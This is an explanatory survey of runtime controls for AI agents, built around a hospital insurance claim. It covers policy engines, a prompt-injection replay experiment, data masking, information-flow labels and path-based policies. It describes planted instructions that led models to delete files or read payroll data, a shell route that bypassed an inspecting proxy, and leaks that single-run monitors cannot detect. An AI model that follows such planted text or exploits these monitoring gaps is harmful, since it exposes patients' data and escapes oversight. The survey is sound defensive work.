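The developers also tried to have the system learn the smallest useful set of tools for each type of task. In production testing, the learned policy offered the agent only a memory search, whatever the task, so AgentWarden had to fall back on hand-written rules. With a second agent framework, the developers found that commands run through its local shell returned real files from the computer without producing a tool call the proxy could inspect. They recommend switching the local shell off.

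### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Organisations can also install ready-made software to control agents' tool use. Microsoft (2026) released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit on 2 April. The toolkit's central package is a policy engine that intercepts an agent's actions before they run and accepts rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a plain format for configuration files. According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, the engine attaches to hooks that LangChain and other frameworks already provide, so developers don't have to rewrite the agent. A hospital could start with the policy engine alone and later add other packages, which give agents cryptographic identities, assign them trust scores from 0 to 1,000, and provide an emergency stop switch.

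Microsoft claims that the engine decides in under 0.1 milliseconds 99% of the time, and that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list for AI agents published by OWASP, a software security foundation. The announcement reports no experiment on how many attacks the toolkit stops.

According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit does not detect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, invented content passed to a permitted tool, or a series of permitted actions that together cause harm. At the hospital, it could reliably refuse `export_records`. But if its rules allowed the agent both to read a psychotherapy note and to write to the insurer, it would not connect the two actions when the agent did one after the other.

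A newer module, the Agent Control Specification, is meant to give developers one common format for specifying when to check an agent's call against policy, which facts to collect for the check and how to enforce the result. Microsoft points out that general policy engines can evaluate a call but have no model of an agent's working loop, so they leave these decisions to developers. Developers often make them separately in prompts, framework code and application code.

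### The paired-replay experiment

Tests of agents' defences often report a single rate of successful attacks. A low rate could mean that the model ignored the attacks or that a check blocked the resulting tool calls. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two explanations.

If each type of control faces a fresh run of the model, one may happen to receive a request to delete a file and another a harmless request to read it. Hagverdiyev instead recorded a single request, made after the model had read the planted text, and replayed it under four types of authorisation, restoring the service to the same state each time:

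- A **broad token** was valid for the task but did not limit actions or resources.
- A **scoped token** named the permitted actions and resources.
- A **key-bound scoped token** also required proof that the sender held a private key, so that a thief could not use the token alone.
- An **external check** sent the scope and the request to Open Policy Agent for a decision.

Each task has a set of permitted pairs of action and resource. The model is compromised if it requests a pair outside that set. Harmful execution occurs only if the service also carries out that request. Authorisation can change only whether the service carries it out.

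The main test used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters each, ran locally and went through every scenario ten times. In one scenario, the user asked for the summary in report.txt and told the agent not to modify anything. Gemma 3 4B followed a planted instruction and requested the file's deletion. The service deleted the file under the broad token and refused under the other three tokens.

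In another scenario, the agent was allowed to read an inventory file, but the planted text directed it to the payroll file instead. An allowlist of tools would have let this request through, because reading files was permitted. The scoped token blocked the request because it specified the inventory file as well as the tool.

| Model | Requests outside the scope | Harmful executions, broad token | Harmful executions, each scoped condition | Safe continuation after a refusal, scoped token |
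|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 | 92.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 | 78.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 | 93.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 | 100% |

The harmful-execution percentages are out of roughly 1,270 to 1,280 valid decisions per model. The planted text misled the models equally often under all four conditions, because each condition received the same requests. Under the broad token, the service carried out 1,649 of the 2,054 requests outside the scope. The other 405 failed for unrelated reasons, such as naming a calendar that did not exist, so Hagverdiyev does not count them as prevented by the scope check.

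The zeros are less impressive than they look because the experiment counted a request as harmful if it fell outside the scope, and the scoped conditions refused all such requests. A correct implementation therefore had to score zero, as Hagverdiyev accepts. The scoped conditions also refused none of the 2,463 permitted requests, which is unsurprising for the same reason. The broad-token results are more informative because they show how often nothing else stopped a misled model from causing damage.

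After each refusal, the model could make one more decision. Hagverdiyev counted it as a safe continuation if the model made a permitted call that succeeded or stopped calling tools. This measure is generous, since an agent that gave up would pass. None of these second decisions caused harm, but Mistral 7B continued safely only about half the time. The main test did not check whether the final answers were correct, so it doesn't show how much useful work the agents completed.

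The checks added little delay. The median round-trip time per request was about 2 milliseconds with the broad token, slightly less with the two scoped tokens, and 14 to 24 milliseconds with Open Policy Agent. The scoped tokens were not necessarily faster to process, because their figures include refused requests, which the service did not carry out. All the programs ran on one machine, so times on a hospital's network could be quite different.

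In the main test, the key-bound token and the external check prevented no more harm than the plain scoped token. That test did not include a stolen token, so it does not show that they are useless. In separate checks, the key-bound version passed all eight cases, including an attempt to use a token without its key.

A small extension used six AgentDojo tasks and Llama 3.2 3B. With planted instructions, the benchmark recorded a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under the broad token and none of 24 under the scoped one. The agent completed the user's task in 5 of those runs under the broad token and 6 under the scoped one. Without an attack, it completed 9 of 24 under each. The agent performed so poorly that the comparison provides little evidence about useful work. In about a third of the attack runs, it never reached the planted text.

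Current models may need the scope check less often, at least against simple attacks. Hagverdiyev ran the scenarios on two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3, and neither made an out-of-scope request in its valid decisions under attack (253 and 234 in the main phase). Those runs therefore did not test enforcement. The planted instructions were simple and fixed, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to the model.

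Hagverdiyev also wrote each scenario's scope of permitted actions and resources by hand, an advantage a hospital would not have. The experiment therefore does not measure errors in deriving scopes from requests, a task the models in Zhu and Wang's tests did badly. Even a correct scope can allow harm through repetition. In an early pilot, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice, and the scope allowed both because it did not limit how many times the agent could make it. A budget of one payment should prevent the second, but no agent reached its limit in a later pilot with such budgets.

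## Masking data the agent does not need to see

A tool call can pass every check on its arguments and still return more than the agent needs. The surgical notes for claim 4471, for example, might begin with a header containing the patient's name, birth date and social security number. Data masking removes these values, or replaces them with stand-ins, before the data reaches the model. If an outside company runs the model, that company never receives the real values. Masking also prevents the agent from pasting the patient's social security number into the wrong message.

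### Five ways to hide a value

Suppose the patient was born on 4 March 1961. Software can hide that date in several ways.

| Method | What the model receives | What the agent can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Typed placeholder | `[BIRTH_DATE]` | The kind of value |
| Realistic substitute | 17 August 1958 | The format, although any age worked out from it is wrong |
| Reversible token | `[BIRTH_DATE_1]`, while the hospital keeps the real date | The kind of value, and the exact date once software restores it |
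| Generalisation | "Aged 60 to 69" | A rough meaning |

The methods overlap, because a placeholder or substitute becomes reversible if the hospital stores the link to the original. Substitutes are riskier if the software fails to restore the original date, because the insurer will notice a stray `[BIRTH_DATE_1]` but may well accept a substitute such as 17 August 1958.

### What claim 4471 allows the hospital to hide

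Neither the agent nor the insurer needs the social security number, so the software can delete it. The reply has to contain the patient's name, but the model can write it with a token in place of the name. The amount on the bill and the date of the operation should stay visible, because the agent has to compare them with the insurer's query.

The birth date is harder to mask if the insurer uses it, along with the name, to match each reply to a member. If the software deletes the date or turns it into an age band, the insurer can't match the reply and the claim stalls. A reversible token avoids this, as long as the hospital's software restores the date before the message leaves.

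Even a reversible token fails if the agent has to reason about the date it replaces. The hospital's file might give the birth date as 4 March 1961 and the insurer's letter might give it as 3 April 1961. If each date had a different token, the model could tell that the two documents disagree, but not that somebody had probably swapped the day and the month. Masking therefore works best for values the agent only has to copy from one place to another.

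### One value from detection to restoration

A reversible system would handle the birth date as follows:

1. **Detection.** `read_record` returns the surgical notes. Before the text enters the model's context, software looks for sensitive values. It can use the labels on database fields, search for patterns such as the digits of a social security number, or run a trained model over free text.
2. **Replacement.** The software puts `[BIRTH_DATE_1]` where the date was.
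3. **Storage.** A table on the hospital's side links the token to 4 March 1961. If the same date appears on the bill, it gets the same token, so the model can tell that the two match.
4. **Output.** The model calls `send_to_insurer` with a letter that contains `[BIRTH_DATE_1]`.
5. **Restoration.** The enforcement layer confirms that the token is in the table and that this recipient may have the date. It then writes the real date into the outgoing letter.

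Restoring a token discloses the data it replaced, so the software must apply the limits on recipients first. Otherwise, a hidden instruction could lead the agent to send `[BIRTH_DATE_1]` to a stranger, and the hospital's system would fill in the date. The software must also mask the tool's result, because a copy of the finished letter would reveal the date to the model.

### Finding the sensitive values

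Detectors both miss sensitive values and mask harmless ones. *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, a training page from Salesforce, which makes customer-management software, gives two examples of harmless values being masked. In one, a ten-digit order number looks like an American telephone number, so the software masks it and the model can't summarise the order. In the other, a user asks for help downloading an Amazon app, but the software masks "Amazon" as a company name. Detectors could also mask a hospital's claim numbers by mistake.

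Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, tested 35 models on 200 documents, about half of them derived from real ones. They labelled two kinds of sensitive text by hand. Mandatory items, such as access keys, are unsafe to share in any setting, while contextual items may or may not be, depending on the circumstances. Their measure, the R-Score, is roughly:

R-Score = coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + penalties)

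A tool's score falls if it masks harmless text or only part of a contextual item. If a document has ten mandatory items and a tool fully masks eight of them, along with parts of two harmless passages, it scores 8 / (10 + 2), or about 0.67.

Large general-purpose models that edited the documents with tools had the highest average score, 0.71, compared with 0.58 for the best small detectors. This is awkward for a hospital, which may be able to use the large models only by sending them the unmasked text.

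The researchers also asked 85 people to mask excerpts from some of the documents. The participants masked 89.4% of the mandatory items and left 94.1% of the harmless passages unmasked. They masked 47.7% of the contextual items on average, but some people masked all of them and others hardly any. The line about the antidepressant in the surgical notes is a contextual item. Whether to mask it depends on who will read it and why, which no detector can determine from the document alone, so the hospital has to supply the rule.

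A detector that finds most sensitive values can still leave most documents exposed. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared five existing tools and pii-roundtrip, Beskorovainyi's own engine, which adds rules to two of those tools. The test documents were synthetic contracts, letters, staff documents and medical summaries in Russian and UK English. The final test used 1,000 documents in each language, and Beskorovainyi published the files and scoring rules before running it. The table gives the results for the UK documents.

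| Tool | Documents with a leak | Identifiers found | Names, addresses and organisations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 58.3% | 95.4% | 88.9% |
| Presidio | 61.1% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
| OpenAI privacy-filter | 81.1% | 95.7% | 84.4% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | 100% | 68.1% | 51.5% |
| pii-roundtrip | 0.2% | 100% | 99.98% |

The best existing tool for Russian, pii-guard, leaked data in 60.8% of documents. An address or organisation counted as leaked only if all of it stayed visible. When partly visible values also counted, the existing tools leaked data in at least 83.5% of documents.

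Much of this is due to the length of the documents. UK documents held about 26 values on average. If a tool independently missed 2% of values, a document with 26 values would have a 41% chance of at least one leak. Typing errors and unusual number formats also raised leak rates. GLiNER Guard leaked in 38.3% of the clean documents and 86.0% of the noisy ones. Some tools also do not look for every kind of value. OpenAI's filter has no category for organisations, and its leak rate falls to 33.0% if organisations are excluded.

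The figures for pii-roundtrip are probably too favourable. The test documents came from the same generator that Beskorovainyi used while developing the engine, and the benchmark contains no real documents. The engine left part of a value visible in 2.1% of the texts in a separate synthetic UK set, where each text contained far fewer values.

### Getting the values back

Restoration also depends on what the model does with the placeholders. Beskorovainyi tested two small local models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B, which each wrote a summary and a reply letter from each of 190 masked documents per language. In the 760 UK English answers, pii-roundtrip restored all but one occurrence of a placeholder, including all 65 that the models had altered.

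Russian was harder because names change with grammatical case. The engine restored only about 94.6% of name placeholders correctly. Most of the errors were surnames in the wrong form, and about a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one faulty name.

Models can also drop placeholders or make up new ones. When pii-guard used its own tags and instructions, more than half of Qwen's answers contained no tags. With pii-roundtrip, Qwen wrote placeholders that the software had never issued, 21 in the UK answers and 85 in the Russian ones. Many of the saved examples were `[ORG_2]`, for an organisation that the document did not name. The software has nothing to restore for an invented placeholder, so the hospital should have `send_to_insurer` refuse any letter that still contains a placeholder.

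Neither that check nor the benchmark would catch a value in the wrong place. The benchmark tested only whether each value appeared somewhere in the restored text, so a letter that swapped the surgeon's and patient's names would have passed.

### Whether the agent can still do its work

Masking is harder for agents than for letters because agents use values to choose tools and fill in arguments. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) studied this with agents that work on software projects. Its system masks what tools return as well as what users type, since an ordinary debugging command can print an access key that then stays in the agent's context.

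SlotGuard replaces secrets such as access keys with fake values in the same format. For details that identify a person or an organisation, it uses typed slots that preserve the useful parts. For example, it turns the file path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` into `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The model can still tell that this is a PDF in a legal folder, but not whose it is or whom it concerns. Each slot has an identifier computed from its type τ and its value *v*:

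u(v) = HMAC_k(τ(v) ‖ v)

HMAC is a keyed hash, which turns its input into a code that others can't reproduce without the key *k*. Each session has its own key, so a value keeps the same identifier throughout a session, but nobody can link two sessions by comparing identifiers.

Xia and Park gave four models 200 synthetic tasks under four conditions. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed.

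| Model | No masking | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 38.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 21.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% | 93.5% |

The choice of stand-in matters a great deal. But all four models scored exactly 2.5% with generic labels, which suggests that the tasks depended almost entirely on the hidden structure. The loss in everyday work might be smaller.

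SlotGuard also removed every sensitive character that the researchers had marked in 9,229 file paths, and none of 852 planted credentials leaked. Without its record of how values relate to each other, 23.5% of the credentials leaked, because some appeared in pieces or inside other text. Keeping structure can still reveal information, such as the existence of a folder called "legal", and Xia and Park do not claim full anonymisation.

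Some agents operate programs through screenshots instead, which a hospital might need for old software that offers no other connection. For *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent runs on Android phones and PCs, and tested eight models. On average, the models correctly judged whether a screen contained private information for 89.0% of Android screens and 63.3% of PC screens. However, they located only 52.9% of the private items on Android and 13.5% on PCs, so they could not have masked the rest.

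The researchers then masked the screenshots and had each model plan its next step. GPT-5 scored each plan from 0 to 4 against the one the same model had made from the unmasked screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.83, just under the researchers' passing mark of 3.0. GUI-Owl-7B, the best of three small models built for operating screens, averaged 1.78. These scores measure how much masking changed the plans, not how many tasks the agents would have finished. In a separate test on 970 Android screenshots, covering private text with black boxes cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of correct clicks from 96.5% to 70.6%. A wrong click in a list of patients could open the wrong file.

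### Why Salesforce switched masking off for agents

Salesforce masks personal data in prompts for several of its AI features and restores it in the answers, but it disabled masking for Agentforce, its platform for building agents. According to Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking*, it did so because masking added delay and disrupted the steps in which an agent plans and acts, and because many customers reported less accurate responses. Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025) also attributes the decision to performance and accuracy.

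Masking remains available for simpler features, such as suggested replies for customer service staff, and for prompts built from a fixed template. According to Salesforce's *Data Masking with Models API*, it also covers programs that call a model directly.

Salesforce still disabled data masking for agents in the summer of 2026, according to a July copy of its *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*. *Agentforce data governance*, an August page by the software vendor Atlan, says the same and cites Salesforce's help pages. Customers could easily miss this, because Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era* lists configurable masking among the safeguards in the layer between agents and models.

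Salesforce's explanation contains no measurements, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy the agents lost. It is also unclear whether better stand-ins would have solved the problem. Salesforce's training page shows plain typed placeholders such as `<Person_0>`, the kind that did badly in Xia and Park's test. But a stand-in with the right format would not help with Salesforce's own example, a request to find accounts similar to a given one, because the agent needs the account's actual details. The delay might be easier to reduce, since SlotGuard's fixed rules took about 14 microseconds per turn, whereas its optional detection model took about 0.7 seconds.

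### Why masked text can still identify a person

If the surgical notes describe a professional goalkeeper who injured his knee in last Saturday's cup final, deleting his name would not hide who he is from anyone who follows football. Other details, such as an unusual job, a small town and the date of an accident, identify people only in combination.

AI agents that can search the web make it much easier to piece together clues to a person's identity. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested agents on 53 interview transcripts, chosen from 1,250 because their speakers had already proved identifiable. After standard software had removed names and other explicit identifiers, agents still identified the speaker in 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on the model. When a language model also rewrote revealing context, the number fell to between 0 and 7. The rates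 for ordinary text would be much lower because these transcripts were selected for being identifiable.

This kind of rewriting suits published research better than insurance claims. It preserved about three-quarters of the information the researchers checked for, but an insurer may need the exact circumstances of an accident to decide who pays.

### The legal status of masked data in Europe

The GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information, which the organisation must keep separately and protect. A reversible masking system meets this definition if the hospital keeps the table of tokens away from the model's provider. Because the hospital can still identify the patient, the masked notes remain personal data for the hospital, and all its GDPR duties still apply.

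It is less obvious whether they are also personal data for the provider, a question the EU's highest court addressed in *EDPS v SRB*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the dispute followed the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice set that ruling aside and sent the case back.

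In *EDPS v. SRB*, the court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If the masking prevents a recipient from identifying anyone in practice, the data might not be personal data for that recipient. *Case C-413/23 P, EDPS v. SRB*, a case note in a law journal, calls this the "relative" approach.

However, the court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's perspective when the SRB collected the comments, so the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation.

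Masking therefore does not remove the Lyon hospital's duty to tell patients who will receive their data, including the company that runs the model. The hospital might argue that the masked notes are not personal data for that company, but it would have to show that the company could not realistically identify the patients. This is hard to show for free text, because detectors often miss names and the remaining details can reveal a lot.

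### Masking or hosting the model inside

The hospital could instead let the model see the real values but run it inside the hospital's own boundary. It could install a model with publicly available weights on its own computers, or use a commercial model in a private part of a cloud service. Salesforce announced a version of the second option for Agentforce, starting with Anthropic's Claude models. The data stays on Salesforce's private network at Amazon, so for a hospital that buys Agentforce, the boundary would be Salesforce's and not its own. According to Salesforce's privacy FAQ, when Amazon or Microsoft hosts a model, customers' data goes to the hosting company and not to the model's maker.

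| Problem | Effect of masking | Effect of hosting inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider keeps or leaks data | Protects the values that the detector finds | Protects all the data, although a cloud company may still process it |
| The agent sends a value to the wrong recipient | Protects values that the software refuses to restore there | None |
| The agent lacks a detail that it needs | Makes this more likely | None |

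Hosting the model in-house would do more than masking to protect claim 4471 from an outside provider. The agent has to read the medical content of the surgical notes, which is their most sensitive part, so masking the patient's name leaves most of that content exposed. Masking is still worthwhile for values that the agent never uses. If the social security number has its own labelled field, the software can delete it reliably and with little effort. Hosting alone would not prevent the agent from sending that number to the wrong person.

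Hosting requires the hospital to pay for hardware and staff, and the agent may be weaker if the hospital runs its own model. A hospital could combine the two approaches by running a detector on its own machines and sending only the masked text to a stronger outside model. Li and colleagues found that two open-weight models that a hospital could run locally rewrote transcripts about as well as a commercial one. But the stronger model would have to work with masked text, which Salesforce's customers complained about.

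If the hospital can neither host a model nor mask enough data, it can ask the provider for a contract that forbids keeping the data or training on it. Salesforce relies on such agreements for Agentforce. They don't affect the agent's accuracy, but the provider still receives the real data, so the hospital depends on it to honor the contract.

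## Limits that span several steps and several agents

Suppose the patient behind claim 4471 has also complained about therapy and has authorised the hospital to use the psychotherapy notes to investigate. One agent handles both matters in the same session. It reads a note for the complaint, then writes to the insurer about the knee. The grant for the complaint covers the read, and the message passes because it has the right claim number and address. If the message contains a line from the note, the hospital has disclosed that line unlawfully, although neither call was improper by itself.

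To prevent this, the enforcement layer has to connect the two calls, either by keeping a history of the agent's steps or by tracking the data as it moves. Both methods have to work across agents too, because the agent that reads the note may not be the one that writes the letter.

### Policies on the path so far

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general account of rules that depend on earlier steps. They call the sequence of steps an agent has completed its path. Each step has a type, an input and an output, and may be a call to a model, a call to a tool or a delegation to another agent. A policy *j* is then a function:

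π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- **A** is the agent's identity, including what the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- **P** is the path so far.
- **s\*** is the action the agent proposes to take next, with its input.
- **Σ** is a state shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The result is the probability that the proposed action would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so an auditor who has the same four inputs can reproduce the score. A policy engine combines the scores of all the policies:

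v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on v, the engine lets the action through, pauses it, or blocks it and ends the task. During a pause it can add a hint to the agent's context or ask a person for approval. The organisation chooses the thresholds.

Fixed access control is a special case of this function. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 otherwise, ignoring the path, the action's input and the shared state. It therefore returns the same value for `send_to_insurer` before and after the agent reads a psychotherapy note. The Cedar policy for that tool is a little more general because it also checks the arguments, but it still ignores the path.

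For most rules, the engine can keep a few running values instead of rereading the whole path at every step. These might include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, the number of steps, and whether a person has approved anything. The hospital's rule could use a single value that records whether the agent has read a psychotherapy note. Once it has, the rule returns 1 for any message that leaves the hospital.

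### A bank's information barrier in numbers

Banks use information barriers to separate staff who advise on confidential deals from staff who trade shares, so that nobody trades on inside knowledge. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank with an advisory agent and a trading agent on either side of such a barrier. Suppose the bank has three policies (the numbers here are invented):

- The **barrier** policy returns 1 if the agent has read data from one side and the action involves the other side, and 0 otherwise.
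- The **export** policy applies when data leaves the bank. It returns the highest sensitivity the agent has read so far, on a scale of 0 to 10, divided by 10.
- The **length** policy returns the number of completed steps divided by 50, to stop agents that run on without finishing.

After ten steps, the advisory agent proposes its next action.

| Most sensitive data read | Proposed action | Barrier | Export | Length | Combined score |
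|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published accounts (1) | Email a client | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Takeover file (8) | Email a client | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Published accounts (1) | Ask the trading agent for a share price | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Takeover file (8) | Ask the trading agent for a share price | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |

For the second row, the calculation is 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.2) = 0.84. If the bank requires approval above 0.5 and blocks above 0.9, the email about the takeover needs approval from a person and the question to the trading agent is blocked. An access list would treat the last two rows identically, because the agent, the tool and the request are the same in both.

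The block in the last row may be a false denial, since anyone can look up a share price. But the question could also reveal to the trading agent which company is a takeover target. The policy cannot distinguish these cases, so it blocks both.

The shared state matters when the advisory agent delegates. If a research agent reads the takeover file and returns a summary, the advisory agent's own path contains no takeover file, so the engine must copy the barrier tag from the research agent's record. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as the minimum that should pass between agents and leave open how much more should. In the engine built by Kyvvu, where two of the three researchers work, updates to the shared state reach other agents after a short delay, so the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once.

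The paper reports no experiment, and the probabilities are probably its least practical part. The combined score is the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Small scores also accumulate, so ten policies that each return 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which could stop an action that no single policy would stop. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this and say that nobody yet has the data to turn the scores into true probabilities. Kyvvu's engine treats the scores as measures of severity. But most useful rules would return only 0 or 1, which makes the calculation trivial, and the benefit then comes entirely from including the path.

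### A database read followed by an external update

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, did test rules over sequences, though on a small scale. Their system vets each tool before an agent may use it and then checks each call during the task. In one case, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Vetting admits both tools because neither one reads sensitive data and also sends data out. The task authorises both calls. ToolGuardian still blocks the workflow, in three steps:

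1. It classifies the database read as a source of sensitive data.
2. It classifies the GitHub update as an external destination, because the call uses the network and changes something on another company's server.
3. It finds that the source came before the destination and that no exception allows this flow.

Ravindran and Deochake wrote the rules in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states conditions and a solver works out what follows from them. They compared this version with ordinary code and with a language model given the rules as text. All three correctly classified 20 scenarios, 8 of which involved several steps. Without its rules about combinations, the ordinary code got the 12 single-call scenarios right but wrongly allowed 4 of the 8 multi-step ones. The language model made five mistakes, four of them false denials, when it received the same facts without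 the explicit rules.

The researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar work. The results without the combination rules are more useful because they show that accurate facts about each call were not enough.

At its best, the rule-based version of vetting rejected six of eight malicious tools and none of eight harmless ones, but it restricted all the harmless tools.

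ToolGuardian's rule also checks only the order of the calls, not whether any database record ended up in the update. If the agent looked up a customer and then marked an unrelated task as finished, the rule would block that too unless somebody had written an exception. Likewise, under the hospital's rule, an agent that has read a psychotherapy note for the complaint can no longer answer the insurer, even with a letter that mentions only the knee.

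### How information-flow labels work

A more precise method follows the data itself. An information-flow label is a mark that records the source or sensitivity of a piece of data and travels with whatever is derived from it. For the patient with the claim and the complaint, labels would work as follows:

1. **Attach.** The records system labels the psychotherapy note `PSYCH`, the surgical notes `SURGICAL` and the bill `BILL`. Software labels the insurer's letter `UNTRUSTED`, because an outsider wrote it.
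2. **Combine.** Anything derived from several inputs carries all their labels, or L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ). A table that draws on the bill and the surgical notes carries both `BILL` and `SURGICAL`.
3. **Compare.** Before a message leaves, the enforcement layer checks that the recipient may receive every label on it, or L(message) ⊆ R(recipient). If the insurer's set is {`BILL`, `SURGICAL`}, a letter that draws on the psychotherapy note fails.
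4. **Release.** A trusted procedure can remove a label when the hospital has decided that a particular result is safe to share. This is called declassification.

Sensitivity labels limit where data may go, and source labels limit what it may influence. With source labels, the layer could refuse to send a message to an address labelled `UNTRUSTED`.

The second step is difficult with a language model. When an ordinary program adds two numbers, software can trace exactly which inputs produced the total. With a model, any part of the context may have affected any word of the output, so the only safe assumption is that the output carries every label in the context. After the agent has read the psychotherapy note, every letter it writes carries `PSYCH`, and the layer blocks them all. Labels used this way block as much legitimate work as the rule about order did.

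### CaMeL and Fides

CaMeL and Fides reduce this over-blocking by keeping labelled data away from the model that plans the work.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads documents and extracts values from them, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks that record before each tool call.

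For claim 4471, the program might fetch the bill and the surgical notes, extract the procedure code, and send a reply to the insurer on file. A hidden instruction in the surgical notes could corrupt the extracted code, but it couldn't add a call to `export_records`, because the planning model never reads the notes. The labels also stay on individual values, so the reply carries only the labels of the values the program put into it. But the planner has to settle most of the steps in advance, which is awkward when the work depends on what the insurer requests in its letter.

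Fides, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. It tracks labels for both sensitivity and trustworthiness. To stop labels from building up, it can store a tool's result in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model answer a narrow question about it. If the planner opens the variable, its context takes on the labels, and the system may refuse some later tool calls.

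*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) rates six guards against eight classes of violation, based on their published designs and without running their code. By its count, CaMeL's design can cover five classes and Fides's can cover seven, though Fides covers one of the seven only by also refusing some legitimate actions.

None of the six covers the remaining class. Suppose the agent reads the psychotherapy note, and the note affects which of two standard sentences it puts in its letter. Neither sentence contains anything from the note, so a system that tracks copied data would not detect the leak. An insurer who knew how the agent usually chooses could still learn something from the choice. Fides's developers acknowledge that it does not prevent such leaks. Software could also label every choice the agent makes after reading restricted data, but according to Pandey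 and colleagues it would then refuse nearly every later disclosure.

### What a check on a single run cannot detect

Pandey and colleagues argue that this last gap is a matter of logic, not engineering. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free or busy, but not why. Suppose slots 10 and 11 are free in two versions of the user's calendar, but another slot holds an ordinary meeting in the first version and a confidential job interview in the second. The assistant offers slot 10 in the first version and slot 11 in the second. Each offer is proper, but the difference between them shows that the confidential reason affected the answer.

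The rule the assistant broke concerns pairs of runs, *t* and *t′*:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here, low is the request and the other unrestricted inputs, and hi is the private context. D picks out the part of that context that the purpose authorises, in this case whether each slot is free. obs is the output, and α picks out the part of it that matters to the policy. In words, if everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same. Chen and colleagues' purpose noninterference is a similar rule for what an agent saves.

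The impossibility proof is short:

1. Any run, compared with itself, satisfies the rule. A single run therefore always complies.
2. A monitor that never raises a false alarm may not flag anything that complies.
3. If the monitor judges one run at a time, it can never flag any run, so it detects no violation of this rule.

The proof holds for any monitor, including a perfect language model, but it depends on strong assumptions. The monitor must judge each run in isolation and raise no false alarms at all, and the agent must have some freedom in what it discloses. If the assistant always had to offer the earliest free slot, a check on one run could confirm that it had done so, and the hidden reason could not affect the offer. A hospital can therefore limit what an agent leaks through its choices by using protocols that fix the content of routine replies more closely.

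The assumption about false alarms matters most in practice, because hospitals already tolerate some false denials. The theorem does not establish how many they would have to accept. The simplest safe rule, which blocks every disclosure once the agent has read anything outside its purpose, would cause a great many false denials. The alternatives are to audit the agent offline on matched cases or to compare runs while it works. If the agent makes random choices, even a comparison gives only statistical evidence, because the agent may offer slot 11 by chance.

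The theorem does not apply to prevention. If the software produces the reply from authorised information only, the private context cannot affect the reply. This requires an extra run and loses any legitimate benefit of using the wider context.

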